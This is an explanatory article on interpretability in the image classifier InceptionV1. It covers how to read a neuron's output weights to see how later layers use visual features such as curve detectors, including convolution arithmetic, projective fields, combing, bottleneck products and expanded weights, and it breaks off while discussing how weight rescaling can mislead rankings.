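# Reading a Neuron's Downstream Connections to See How a Visual Feature Is Used

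## What does it mean to follow a visual feature forward through a network?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a guess at what it shows. For most of the 2010s, the usual design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes numbers from those of the layer before. The units that compute these numbers are called neurons. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each neuron responds to, by adjusting several million connection strengths, called weights, until the guesses improve. After training, many neurons respond to something a person can name, such as an edge, a patch of fur, or a curved line. A visual feature is a property of the image that the network represents in this way.

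A researcher can study a neuron that detects a visual feature by working backwards to find the image patterns that make it fire, or forwards to find which neurons in later layers it excites or inhibits, and at what positions in the image. Working forwards starts with the neuron's output weights, the numbers that link it to the next layer. For example, a neuron for curved lines might feed into one for circles or one for the rims of cups. Anyone can read these links from the weights, though it takes some preparation.

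### The arithmetic of a convolutional layer

*From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that if every neuron had its own weight for every pixel of a one-megapixel greyscale photograph, a layer of only 1,000 neurons would need a billion weights. A convolutional layer needs far fewer. Each neuron takes its input from a small window, because neighbouring pixels are the most closely related, and the layer applies the same weights at every window position, because a whisker's place in the image doesn't change what it is.

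A neuron outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position of the window. Engineers call this grid a channel, and some writers use "neuron" to mean a single cell of it. In research on circuits, "neuron" usually means the whole channel, which is the relevant sense for reading weights because all the cells share the same weights.

To get the output of neuron $o$ at position $y$, the layer multiplies each input in the window by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

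$$\text{out}_o(y) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_o + \sum_{d}\sum_{i} w[d,i,o]\; a_i(y+d)\Big)$$

Here $a_i(y+d)$ is the activation, or output, of neuron $i$ in the previous layer at a distance $d$ from the centre of the window. The offset $d$ runs over every cell of the window, so a 5×5 window has 25 offsets. The constant $b_o$ is the bias, which makes the neuron easier or harder to activate whatever the input. The last step, ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Princeton University's *Theory of Deep Learning* writes the weighted sum in much the same way, with each weight indexed by offset, input channel and output channel.

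Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that the weights between two such layers form a single four-dimensional array, with two axes for the relative position $d$, one for the input neuron $i$ and one for the output neuron $o$. The input weights of neuron $o$ are all the entries with that $o$, and the output weights of neuron $i$ are all the entries with that $i$. Each weight $w[d,i,o]$ is therefore in both lists, and the network doesn't store output weights separately.

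The geometry does change with the point of view. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that neuron $i$ responds to a curve, neuron $o$ responds to a circle, and the weight between them at the offset "two cells up" is 0.5. For the circle neuron, this means that a curve two cells above counts towards a circle here, while for the curve neuron it means that a curve here counts towards a circle two cells below. If $d$ is the offset, activity of $i$ at position $x$ reaches $o$ at position $x-d$, so the grid of weights between the two neurons rotates by 180 degrees when read forwards.

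If the connection has a weight of 0.5 and the curve neuron fires with a strength of 4, the circle neuron's total rises by 2. With a weight of −0.5, it would fall by 2. The signs are easy to interpret because ReLU prevents activations in the earlier layer from being negative, so a positive weight can only raise the later neuron's total and a negative weight can only lower it. But ReLU also means that the weight alone doesn't determine whether the later neuron's output changes. If the circle neuron's total is −3 without the curve neuron's input, adding 2 brings it to −1, and ReLU gives an output of zero in both cases.

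### InceptionV1

Most of what researchers know about following features forward comes from one network, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet, as an entry in that year's ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the challenge was to sort them into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Some categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, which helps to explain why so much of the network deals with dogs. An ensemble of seven versions won the classification contest, with the right category missing from its five best guesses for 6.67 per cent of the images. A single version, given a single crop of each image, missed 10.07 per cent.

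The network takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. As the signal moves through them, the grid of positions gets coarser and the number of neurons grows. The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the layer names are the ones the circuits researchers adopted.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Neurons | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | edges, colour contrasts |
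| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | edges, with some tolerance for exact position |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | longer lines, corners, very small curves |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | early curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | full curve detectors, circles, spirals, object boundaries |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | complex shapes, three-dimensional forms |

The layers up to mixed3b contain 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. The network shrinks the grid between mixed3b and mixed4a, and at two earlier points, using max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

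The "mixed" layers are Inception blocks, which split into four parallel branches that share the same input. Three branches apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows, and the fourth applies max pooling followed by a 1×1 window. The block then places the four sets of outputs side by side and passes them to the next block. Large windows need many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first reduce their input through a bottleneck, a 1×1 step with few channels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck cuts 256 inputs to 32. By the paper's figures, the branch then needs about 85,000 weights, while a direct connection would need about 614,000.

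The bottleneck complicates the formula above. It has its own ReLU, so a neuron in mixed3a and a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b have no single stored weight between them at a given offset. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as the connection, acknowledging that this ignores one non-linear step.

A branch restricts which inputs its neurons can use but not where their output goes, because the block joins its branches before the next block begins. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, for example, can influence all four branches of mixed4a. Related neurons still tend to gather in one branch. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that all 30 curve-related features they counted in mixed3b were in the 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They estimated the odds of this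 happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰. The larger window may be part of the reason, since a curve is easier to detect over a larger area. But it can hardly be the whole reason, because the 5×5 branch of the preceding layer, mixed3a, specialises in colour and has no curve detectors.

### The circuits programme

Chris Olah began trying to explain individual neurons by their weights in 2018, and built several of the tools for doing so. Gabriel Goh extended the work. Nick Cammarata then took it to larger and deeper circuits and studied curve detectors in detail, while Ludwig Schubert examined neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture. All four worked at OpenAI. Their essay *Zoom In* appeared in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020 and opened the Circuits thread, a series that ran into the spring of 2021. Pictures of first-layer weights were already common by then,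 because those weights connect directly to colours. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues believed that nobody before the project had read meaningful algorithms off the weights between hidden layers, which are the layers between the input pixels and the final output.

The essay called its central claims speculative, including the claim that networks consist of understandable features. Other researchers argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, or that people had misinterpreted neurons that seemed meaningful. This dispute is one reason the team spent months studying a handful of curve detectors. Curves are simple enough to draw as needed but much more complex than edges, which almost everyone agrees are detected in the first layer.

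Researchers have continued to use InceptionV1 as a test bed. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied its later layers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned patterns. He reported that similar features recur in branches with the same window size from mixed4a to mixed4e.

### How a neuron gets a label

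A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.5 between neuron 112 and neuron 340 without a description of both neurons. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the analyst has to name the variables before the instructions make sense. The circuits researchers named neurons mainly by looking at two kinds of picture.

The first is a synthetic image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to make one. The method starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine speckle that activates the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. Practitioners therefore penalise fine detail,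 or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive. The advantage of the resulting image is that whatever appears in it is there because it made the neuron fire more, whereas a photograph contains plenty that merely happened to be present.

Dataset examples, the other kind of picture, are real images that activate the neuron, ideally sampled across the range from weak to strong. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors show clocks, so someone who saw only those might well take it for a clock detector. But real images are varied, whereas an optimised image tends to show a single extreme case. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of neuron 143 in mixed4a, whose optimised image has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and rewarded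 them for differing from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element turned out to be fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

A neuron's label is a hypothesis, and a single picture is weak evidence for it. Some neurons don't fit any simple label. For example, one in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars.

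### The curve detectors of mixed3b

Ten neurons in mixed3b make up the best-studied group in the network. Each responds to a curved line or boundary in its own preferred orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, though it tolerates a fairly wide range of radii. Brightness and texture make little difference. For reasons nobody has settled, each neuron also mildly prefers different colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines perpendicular to it, like the teeth of a comb.

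Olah and colleagues report that artificial drawings of curves excite each of these curve detectors only near its expected orientation, and that straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly. As one slowly rotates a photograph that makes one detector fire, its response weakens and the next detector starts to fire. Together the ten detectors cover the full 360 degrees, but a couple of the gaps between them are wider than the rest. Other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill those gaps.

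The neurons are inactive most of the time. Neuron 379, which received the closest attention, fires in about 11 per cent of cases across the dataset, and usually weakly. A member of the team sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without looking at the neuron's activations. His labels suggest that curves and imperfect curves account for about 55 per cent of its average output. Closer inspection found faint curves in many of the crops he had not counted as curves, so this figure probably understates how selective the neuron is. Even so, the estimate suggests that the neuron is less selective than the clean arcs in the optimised images imply.

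### Features, families, circuits and clients

In *Zoom In*, a feature is a quantity that the network computes from the image, often the activation of one neuron and sometimes a weighted combination of several. "A curve facing upwards" is an example. A family is a set of features in one layer that respond to small variations of the same thing, such as the ten curve detectors. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional layer, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

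A client is a later neuron that relies on a given earlier one. The standard example is a circle detector, which is a client of curve detectors. A client must be in a later layer, since a neuron can only draw on layers before its own, but the definition doesn't specify how large a weight must be to count as reliance. The circle and spiral detectors in mixed3b are clients of the earlier curve detectors in mixed3a, and the ten neurons described above have clients from mixed4a onwards.

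Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves. Four concern what makes the neurons fire, from optimised images to rotated photographs. Another examines the weights that build the detectors, and another replaces those weights with hand-written ones that produce much the same behaviour. The remaining argument follows the detectors' connections forward to the later neurons that use them. If the detectors signal curves, those later neurons should respond to things with curves in them. The ones the researchers found respond to circles, spirals and surfaces that bend in three dimensions.

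## Why is knowing what excites a neuron not enough to say what it is for?

The case for judging a neuron by its outputs came from brain research, three decades before the circuits work. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to oriented bars and edges than to spots of light. Neuroscientists then generally assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky doubted this inference in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987). Boundaries are rare in images, yet most neurons in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. These neurons also respond more weakly to texture and gradual changes in brightness, and those responses might carry useful information too.

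### The projective field

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained an artificial network to work out how a surface curves from the light and dark in a picture of it. At any point on a surface, the curvature is greatest along one line and least along another at right angles. A cylinder, for example, is flat along its length and curved around its circumference, while a ball curves equally in every direction. The greatest and least curvatures describe the local shape, but they are hard to recover from an image because brightness also depends on where the light comes from and which way the surface faces.

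The network's input imitated the signals that reach the visual cortex, and its output layer gave the curvatures. Hidden units connected the input to the output. Back-propagation set their weights by working out how each weight contributed to the error at the output and adjusting it to reduce that error. The researchers didn't specify what the hidden units should respond to.

After training the network, Lehky and Sejnowski examined each hidden unit's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark in the input that drives it. The receptive fields looked surprisingly like those of the cortical neurons that neuroscientists took for edge and bar detectors. An experimenter who tested one of these units with bars of light would probably have called it an edge detector too. But the network had no output for edges. Its hidden units affected its answers only through their connections to the curvature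 outputs, so they could only contribute to estimating curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski called a neuron's connections to later stages of processing its "projective field", and argued that understanding a neuron's function requires considering both its projective field and its receptive field.

The model shows that a receptive field of this kind is compatible with at least two functions, and that recording more responses to bars and edges wouldn't show which one a neuron serves. It doesn't establish that neurons in a real cortex compute curvature.

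Neuroscientists took up the idea slowly, in part because a projective field is hard to measure in living tissue, where the experimenter has to drive one cell while recording from many others. *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (van Hemmen and Sejnowski, 2006), a collection of open questions from specialists, includes Sejnowski's own question of what the projective fields of cortical neurons are.

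The retina is easier to work with, and several measurements come from salamanders. In *The Projective Field of a Retinal Amacrine Cell*, de Vries, Baccus and Meister (2011) activated single amacrine cells, which modify signals on their way through the retina. Nearby ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, became less sensitive to visual stimuli, and more distant ones became more sensitive. The effect could change sign even within the receptive field of one ganglion cell. In a convolutional network, the counterpart would be a grid of output weights that is negative in the middle and positive around the edge.

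In *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, Asari and Meister stimulated single bipolar cells, the main excitatory cells on the route to the ganglion cells. Each bipolar cell's signal spread to many types of ganglion cells over a surprisingly large distance, and its effect varied with the visual context. The weights of a trained image classifier don't change from one picture to the next, but ReLU can still cancel a connection's effect in one picture and not in another.

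In retinal research, a neuron's "projective field" covers more than the output weights studied in circuits research. de Vries and colleagues define it as the neuron's effects, in space and time, on all the circuit's outputs. For a neuron in mixed3b, that would include its effect on the scores for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The output weights cover only the first step, from mixed3b to mixed4a, but they are available in full for every neuron without an experiment.

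### The argument from use

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves. One, which they call "feature use", is that later neurons use the signal as one would expect if it stood for a curve. The other six, from optimised images to hand-written weights, all concern how the image activates the neuron.

Of the seven arguments, only feature use depends on what the rest of the network does with the signal. If someone froze InceptionV1 up to mixed3b and retrained the later layers on a new task, such as grading fabrics by their weave, the other six arguments would give the same results because nothing they depend on would have changed, but the clients might be quite different.

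Olah and colleagues take the seven arguments together to establish that curves make these neurons fire, that each neuron responds to its own range of orientations, and that any other stimulus that excites them must be rare or have a weaker effect. Oddly, they use the evidence about feature use only to support these conclusions about what excites the neurons.

In Lehky and Sejnowski's network, the neurons' outputs contradicted the obvious interpretation of their inputs. For the curve detectors, inputs and outputs support the same interpretation, which is informative because they can differ. For instance, some neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer look like triangle detectors, but later layers often seem to use them only to detect several edges at once.

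The agreement is stronger evidence when the expected use is stated more precisely. A connection from a curve neuron to a circle neuron is weak evidence that the first neuron signals curves. A detector of short straight edges could also feed the circle neuron, since any small piece of a circle's outline is nearly straight. The positions of the weights are more informative. If a neuron that responds to arcs shaped like the top of a circle does signal those arcs, it should excite the circle neuron from the upper part of that neuron's window. It should do little, or inhibit the circle neuron, from the lower part, where the outline bends the other way. A neuron for horizontal edges should excite the circle neuron from both places, because the outline is horizontal at the top and at the bottom.

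A circle looks the same however it is rotated, so if two curve detectors in the same family prefer orientations 90 degrees apart, their grids of weights to the circle neuron should be roughly the same, with one turned by 90 degrees.

Several findings would count against the claim:

- The weights from an arc neuron to a circle neuron are equally positive at the top and the bottom of the window.
- The grids don't turn with the preferred orientation.
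- The arc neuron inhibits circle neurons at the positions where an arc would complete the circle.
- Its largest positive weights go to neurons that have nothing to do with curves, such as detectors of plain colour.

Small weights are harder to judge. Olah and colleagues describe shape and three-dimensional geometry as the main uses of curve detectors, and acknowledge many weaker connections to other features. They don't say how strong those connections could be in total before they undermined this account. A hundred small weights can influence a layer as much as a few large ones, so a neuron could have a secondary function even if no single connection stands out. For small circuits, Olah and colleagues regard claims about function as falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

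### Naming the clients

The argument also requires independent evidence that a client involves curves. This is harder to get than it sounds, because a client is usually named from a picture, and that picture partly depends on the connection in question.

An optimised image raises a neuron's activation by raising the activations of the earlier neurons that excite it. If the curve detectors have large positive weights to a downstream neuron, that neuron's optimised image will tend to contain whatever the curve detectors respond to. If the detectors had responded to stripes instead, the image would have contained stripes, and a reader could have concluded just as easily that stripe detectors feed neurons that respond to stripes. Photographs share the problem to some degree, since the ones that excite the downstream neuron most will tend to contain what excites its inputs.

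So some resemblance between a neuron's optimised image and those of the downstream neurons that use it is guaranteed, but the shared features need not be sensibly arranged. If a downstream neuron's positive weights from curve detectors lay at haphazard positions, its optimised image would be a jumble of arcs. When the arcs join into a ring or a spiral, that arrangement, rather than the mere presence of arcs, is evidence of how the weights are organised.

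The reasoning can be circular in a second way. When the circuits researchers sorted the neurons of the first five layers into groups, they looked at pictures but also considered how the previous layer builds each neuron and how the next layer uses it. This is a reasonable way to name neurons, but if a neuron is called a circle detector partly because curve detectors feed it, that label can't then confirm what the curve detectors are for. The neurons also weren't studied equally closely. Some received enough study to fill an article while others got a few minutes, so a downstream neuron's label may be less reliable than the one it is supposed to support.

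The researchers present neuron 406 in mixed4a as an example of how subjective labelling a neuron can be. At first it looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. But the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and the researchers came to think of it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Both labels involve curves, so the argument from use holds under either one. It might not hold for a neuron that one person labels a wheel detector and another labels a detector of shiny metal patches.

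One remedy is to work out what the downstream neuron detects before looking at its weights. A researcher could show a supposed circle neuron drawings of circles, broken rings, squares and scattered arcs, record which ones excite it, predict where each curve detector ought to connect, and then check the weights against that written prediction. The team's blind sorting of image crops for curve detector 379 would work equally well for a downstream neuron.

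### What training selects

The circuits researchers also had a general reason to expect that every feature has a use. Gradient descent, the procedure that changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error, should create a feature only if it is useful to features in later layers. InceptionV1, for example, developed curve detectors even though its training rewarded only correct categories, which the network outputs many layers later.

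The arithmetic of training makes this more precise. To decide how to change a neuron's input weights, the procedure first works out how the error $L$ would respond to a small change in the neuron's activation. For neuron $i$ at position $x$ in a plain convolutional network, this is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i(x)} = \sum_{o}\sum_{d} w[d,i,o]\;\delta_o(x-d)$$

Here $\delta_o(y)$ is the change in the error for a small rise in the total of neuron $o$ at position $y$. It is zero wherever ReLU has set that neuron's output to zero. If neuron $i$'s output weights $w[d,i,o]$ were all zero, the whole sum would be zero, and training would not change the neuron's input weights, apart from the effect of any general penalty on large weights. Training therefore shapes a neuron's response through its output weights. The bottlenecks in InceptionV1 add another step of the same kind, but training still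 acts on the neuron only through the later layers.

This is a good reason to look at a neuron's downstream connections, but it supports less than the slogan suggests. The sum describes the benefit of a change at one moment in training, and a later neuron that once used a feature may now use a better source. Training can also leave features poorly developed. InceptionV1's first layer contains the usual edge and colour-contrast detectors, but they are messier than those of other models. The circuits team suspected that too little of the error signal had reached the early layers, since the network predates the techniques that made deep networks easier to train. There is therefore no reason to assume that every irregularity in those filters has a purpose.

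The error signal at a given position is a single number for the neuron's whole activation, so it can favour a response that helps on balance, along with properties of that response that don't help.

### Combing

The curve detectors' mild preference for short perpendicular lines on either side of the curve is a property of this doubtful kind. The researchers call it "combing". It also appears in line detectors and in practically every other shape feature built from lines, and it occurs in many models, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. There is even weak evidence for it in a macaque. When a team used a process like feature visualization on a neuron in area V4 of the monkey's visual cortex, one of the images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it.

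The researchers listed four possible explanations without favouring any. Many curves in the modern world do have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might help the network to detect fur. Or the reason might be contrast, because a curve stands out most clearly against lines that run in a very different direction, and perpendicular lines differ the most.

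The last explanation is that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. Such a detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, so it should respond less when other lines run parallel to the curve. A negative weight from detectors of parallel lines would achieve this, but the total would keep falling as those lines got stronger. A positive weight from detectors of perpendicular lines also works, because lines in one direction already suppress the early detectors for the other direction, and it limits how far the total can fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perpendicular-line detector fires at 3 and has a weight of 0.2 to the curve detector, adding 0.6. Parallel lines can silence it and remove the 0.6, but no more, however strong they are. This arrangement needs no extra neurons, but it also makes the curve detector fire more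 when there are real perpendicular lines.

Combing recurs in many networks, but that doesn't show it is useful in itself, because a shortcut that gradient descent easily finds would also recur.

Output weights can help with some of these explanations, but they can't show whether a downstream neuron benefits from the curve or from the comb, because each weight multiplies the neuron's whole activation. If a clean curve produces an activation of 4, and a fainter curve with a comb also produces 4, the downstream neuron receives the same input from it in both cases.

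The fur explanation is the easiest to test, because it predicts which neurons the curve detectors should feed into. Fur detectors such as neuron 143 in mixed4a should receive positive weights from the curve detectors, spread across the window, since fur is a texture with no fixed outline. Weights close to zero or negative would count against the explanation, at least for direct connections. If the weights were positive but lay along an arc, the rounded outline of an animal would be the more likely reason. The models trained on Places365 already make fur less plausible as a general cause, because scene photographs give a network much less reason to specialise in dogs.

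Connections to wheel and clock detectors are harder to interpret. Wheels and clocks are round, so their detectors would use curve detectors even if combing didn't exist. One could check whether the curve detectors with the strongest combing also have the largest weights to wheel detectors, but with ten neurons in the family, it would be hard to rule out chance.

Output weights can't distinguish the contrast explanation from the side-effect explanation, because both concern how the neuron arrives at its activation and predict the same connections to later neurons, with the same weights. Separating them would mean editing the input weights to remove the response to perpendicular lines while keeping the limited inhibition from parallel lines, then checking whether the later layers perform worse.

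## How are a neuron's output weights read, step by step?

Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read a neuron's output weights, and most of the work is bookkeeping. For example, a researcher might want to find out which neurons in the next layer, mixed4a, use a curve detector in mixed3b.

### From the weight array to a ranked list

To read a neuron's weights forwards, we fix it as the input neuron in the four-dimensional weight array and let the output neuron vary. This leaves one small grid of weights for each neuron in the next layer, so a neuron in mixed3b has 512 grids, one for each neuron in mixed4a.

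Few people would study 512 grids closely, so the next step is to rank them. The circuits researchers measure the strength of a connection by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the grid:

$$\|w_{i\to o}\| = \sqrt{\sum_d w[d,i,o]^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a strongly inhibited neuron ranks as high as a strongly excited one. A plain sum would rank the inhibited neuron lower, and it would also let positive and negative weights cancel. If a 3×3 grid has weights of 0.4 along the top row, zeros in the middle and −0.4 along the bottom, the sum is zero but the L2 norm is about 0.98.

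Equal norms can have different effects when the window sizes differ, though. A single weight of 0.5 has the same norm as a 5×5 grid filled with weights of 0.1. If the feature appears at one position only, the single weight adds 0.5 to the later neuron's total for each unit of activation, and the grid adds 0.1. If the feature is a texture that fills the window, the single weight still adds 0.5, but the grid adds 2.5. It is therefore safer to rank the neurons of each branch separately.

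The list has no natural end, because a long tail of small weights follows the large ones. A reader can check a cutoff by calculating the chosen neurons' share of the total squared weight. If 20 neurons each have a norm of 0.7 and the other 492 each have a norm of 0.1, the top 20 hold about two-thirds of the total, so about a third goes unread. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much of a network's behaviour depends on the tail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid most of the problem by training language models with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. It is unclear whether conclusions from such models carry over to a network trained in the ordinary way, like InceptionV1.

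### Labels, signs and positions

The reader then labels the neurons at the top of the list, usually with an optimised image for each, backed up by photographs. How much work this takes depends on the layer. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. If coverage means the share of neurons, only about one in four of the later neurons had a good explanation. Others have therefore already described most of the neurons in mixed3b that a mixed3a neuron feeds into, but the reader has to label more of them when going from mixed3b to mixed4a.

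Once the labels are in place, a positive weight means that the feature at that offset is evidence for whatever the later neuron detects, and a negative weight means that the feature is evidence against it.

To read the offsets forwards, rotate each grid by 180 degrees. Here is an invented 3×3 grid from a curve detector to a later neuron, before and after the rotation:

$$\text{stored: }\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0\\0.3&0&-0.1\\0&-0.1&-0.3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{read forwards: }\begin{pmatrix}-0.3&-0.1&0\\-0.1&0&0.3\\0&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

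In the stored grid, the 0.5 at the upper left means a curve to the upper left of the later neuron excites it. Seen from the curve, the later neuron is to the lower right, which is where the 0.5 appears in the rotated grid. So a curve makes the later neuron more likely to fire at positions to the curve's lower right and less likely at positions to its upper left. If the curve detector responds most to arcs shaped like the upper left of a circle, this is how it should connect to a circle detector, because the centre of the circle lies to the lower right of such an arc.

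In InceptionV1, OpenAI identifies neuron 447 of mixed4c as a car detector built from two mixed4b neurons, a wheel detector (373) and a window detector (237). Olah and colleagues found that the car detector responds to wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. Read forwards, these weights mean that the wheel detector excites the car detector at positions above the wheel, and the window detector excites it at positions below the car window.

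Offsets are measured in grid cells rather than pixels. InceptionV1 shrinks its grid between mixed3b and mixed4a, so neighbouring cells in mixed4a are 16 pixels apart in the original image. A 5×5 window in that layer reaches two cells, or 32 pixels, to each side of its centre, and somewhat further if you include the area of the image that each mixed3b neuron covers.

### Multiplying through a bottleneck

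The procedure so far assumes that the network stores a grid for every pair of neurons, which isn't true for half of mixed4a. According to the sizes Szegedy and colleagues published, 192 of the layer's 512 neurons are in the 1×1 branch, 208 in the 3×3 branch, 48 in the 5×5 branch and 64 in the pooling branch. The 3×3 and 5×5 branches, which make up that half, both begin with a bottleneck, so a reader has to construct their grids.

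Let $u[i,k]$ be the weight from neuron $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $v[d,k,o]$ the weight from that channel to neuron $o$ at offset $d$. The combined weight is

$$w[d,i,o] = \sum_k u[i,k]\,v[d,k,o]$$

Suppose that the bottleneck has only two channels, A and B, and that the curve detector's weights to them are 0.5 and −0.4. The calculation for three of the 25 offsets in a 5×5 window, with invented weights, is:

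| Offset | Weight from A | Weight from B | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper left | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
| centre | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.15 |
| lower right | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.22 |

Doing the same for the other 22 offsets completes the grid, which the reader can then rank and interpret like any other.

The product ignores the ReLU inside the bottleneck, so its prediction can be wrong. In the same example, if the curve detector fires at 2, it adds 1.0 to channel A and subtracts 0.8 from channel B. But if the other inputs bring channel B only to 0.3, the ReLU stops it at zero, so it loses only 0.3. Assuming that channel A stays above zero, a curve at the centre then changes the later neuron's total by 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05. The combined weight predicts −0.30, which has the right sign here but makes the inhibition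 six times too strong.

A narrow bottleneck also limits which grids are possible. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4a, all 480 neurons of mixed3b send their signals through 16 channels. For any one client in that branch, each of the 480 grids is therefore a mixture of the same 16 grids, and two mixed3b neurons with the same weights into the bottleneck have identical grids. *Visualizing Weights* advises against stopping at the bottleneck and interpreting its channels instead, because so few channels carry so much information that many of them respond to several unrelated things.

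The pooling branch takes the largest activation in a 3×3 neighbourhood and multiplies it by a single weight. The circuits researchers display that weight as if it applied at all nine positions, so a weight of 0.4 appears as a 3×3 block of 0.4s. This is exact for a feature that fires at only one of the nine positions. If the feature fires at 5, 2 and 1 in three of them, the contribution calculated from the block is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, but the network adds only 0.4 × 5 = 2. The repeated weight also has an L2 norm of 1.2 instead of 0.4, so neurons in this branch can rank too high as clients of a texture detector, which tends to fire at many neighbouring positions.

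### Expanded weights

Multiplying through a bottleneck is the simplest use of what *Visualizing Weights* calls expanded weights. These are the product of the weights of successive layers, with the non-linear steps between them ignored or replaced by the closest linear ones. They make it possible to connect a neuron to others two or more layers ahead. If both layers have windows larger than 1×1, the offsets along each path add up:

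$$E[d,i,o] = \sum_k \sum_{d_1+d_2=d} w_1[d_1,i,k]\,w_2[d_2,k,o]$$

Here $k$ runs over the neurons in the middle layer. A curve might excite a middle neuron one cell to its right, which excites a later neuron one cell further down. That path contributes to the curve's effect on the later neuron one cell right and one cell down. Two successive 3×3 windows give a 5×5 grid of expanded weights.

Writing out these sums for four branches at a time would be tedious. The circuits researchers let the computer obtain them as gradients, in three steps:

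1. Replace the non-linear operations. ReLU becomes a step that passes every number through unchanged, and averaging can stand in for max pooling.
2. Choose a later neuron and a position near the middle of its grid, away from the edges of the image.
3. Compute the derivative of that neuron's total, before its own ReLU, with respect to every activation in the earlier layer.

In a network with only linear steps, this derivative is the same for every picture and equals the expanded weight. In the bottleneck example, the derivative for a curve at the upper left is 0.26. Standard machine-learning software computes these derivatives automatically, so a researcher studying an unfamiliar network doesn't need to find out which variable in the program holds which weights.

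Each gradient gives all the inputs of one later neuron. Reading forwards from a single curve detector therefore requires repeating the calculation for each later neuron that might use it, which is feasible for 512 of them. A shortcut is to take the linear version of the network, set all the biases to zero, give the curve detector an activation of 1 at one position, set everything else in its layer to zero, and run the later layers as usual. The responses across the later layer are the curve detector's expanded output weights, already oriented for reading forwards. If the network shrinks its grid between the two layers, these weights depend slightly on the starting position, so it is worth averaging over a few positions.

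Expanded weights can reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated set of connections. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of neuron 208 in mixed3b, which responds to a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs from mixed3a are several detectors that compare black and white with colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, shows that these inputs together respond to an absence of colour in the centre. Across several layers, expanded weights often form smooth lobes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals, which nobody has firmly interpreted. If an earlier neuron excites a later one by one route and inhibits it by another, the expanded weights can also cancel out and hide a strong influence.

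### Why the largest weights can mislead

Even with every grid in hand, the ranking has a flaw that the grids themselves don't reveal. It comes from a property of ReLU. For any positive number $c$,

$$\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$$

Multiplying any neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number $c$ also multiplies its total and its activation by $c$. If its output weights are then divided by $c$, each downstream neuron receives $(w/c) \times (ca)$, which equals the $w \times a$ it received before. Max pooling doesn't disturb this, since the largest of several activations also becomes $c$ times as large. The network therefore gives the same answer to every picture, though the neuron's output weights can now be a tenth or ten times their former size.

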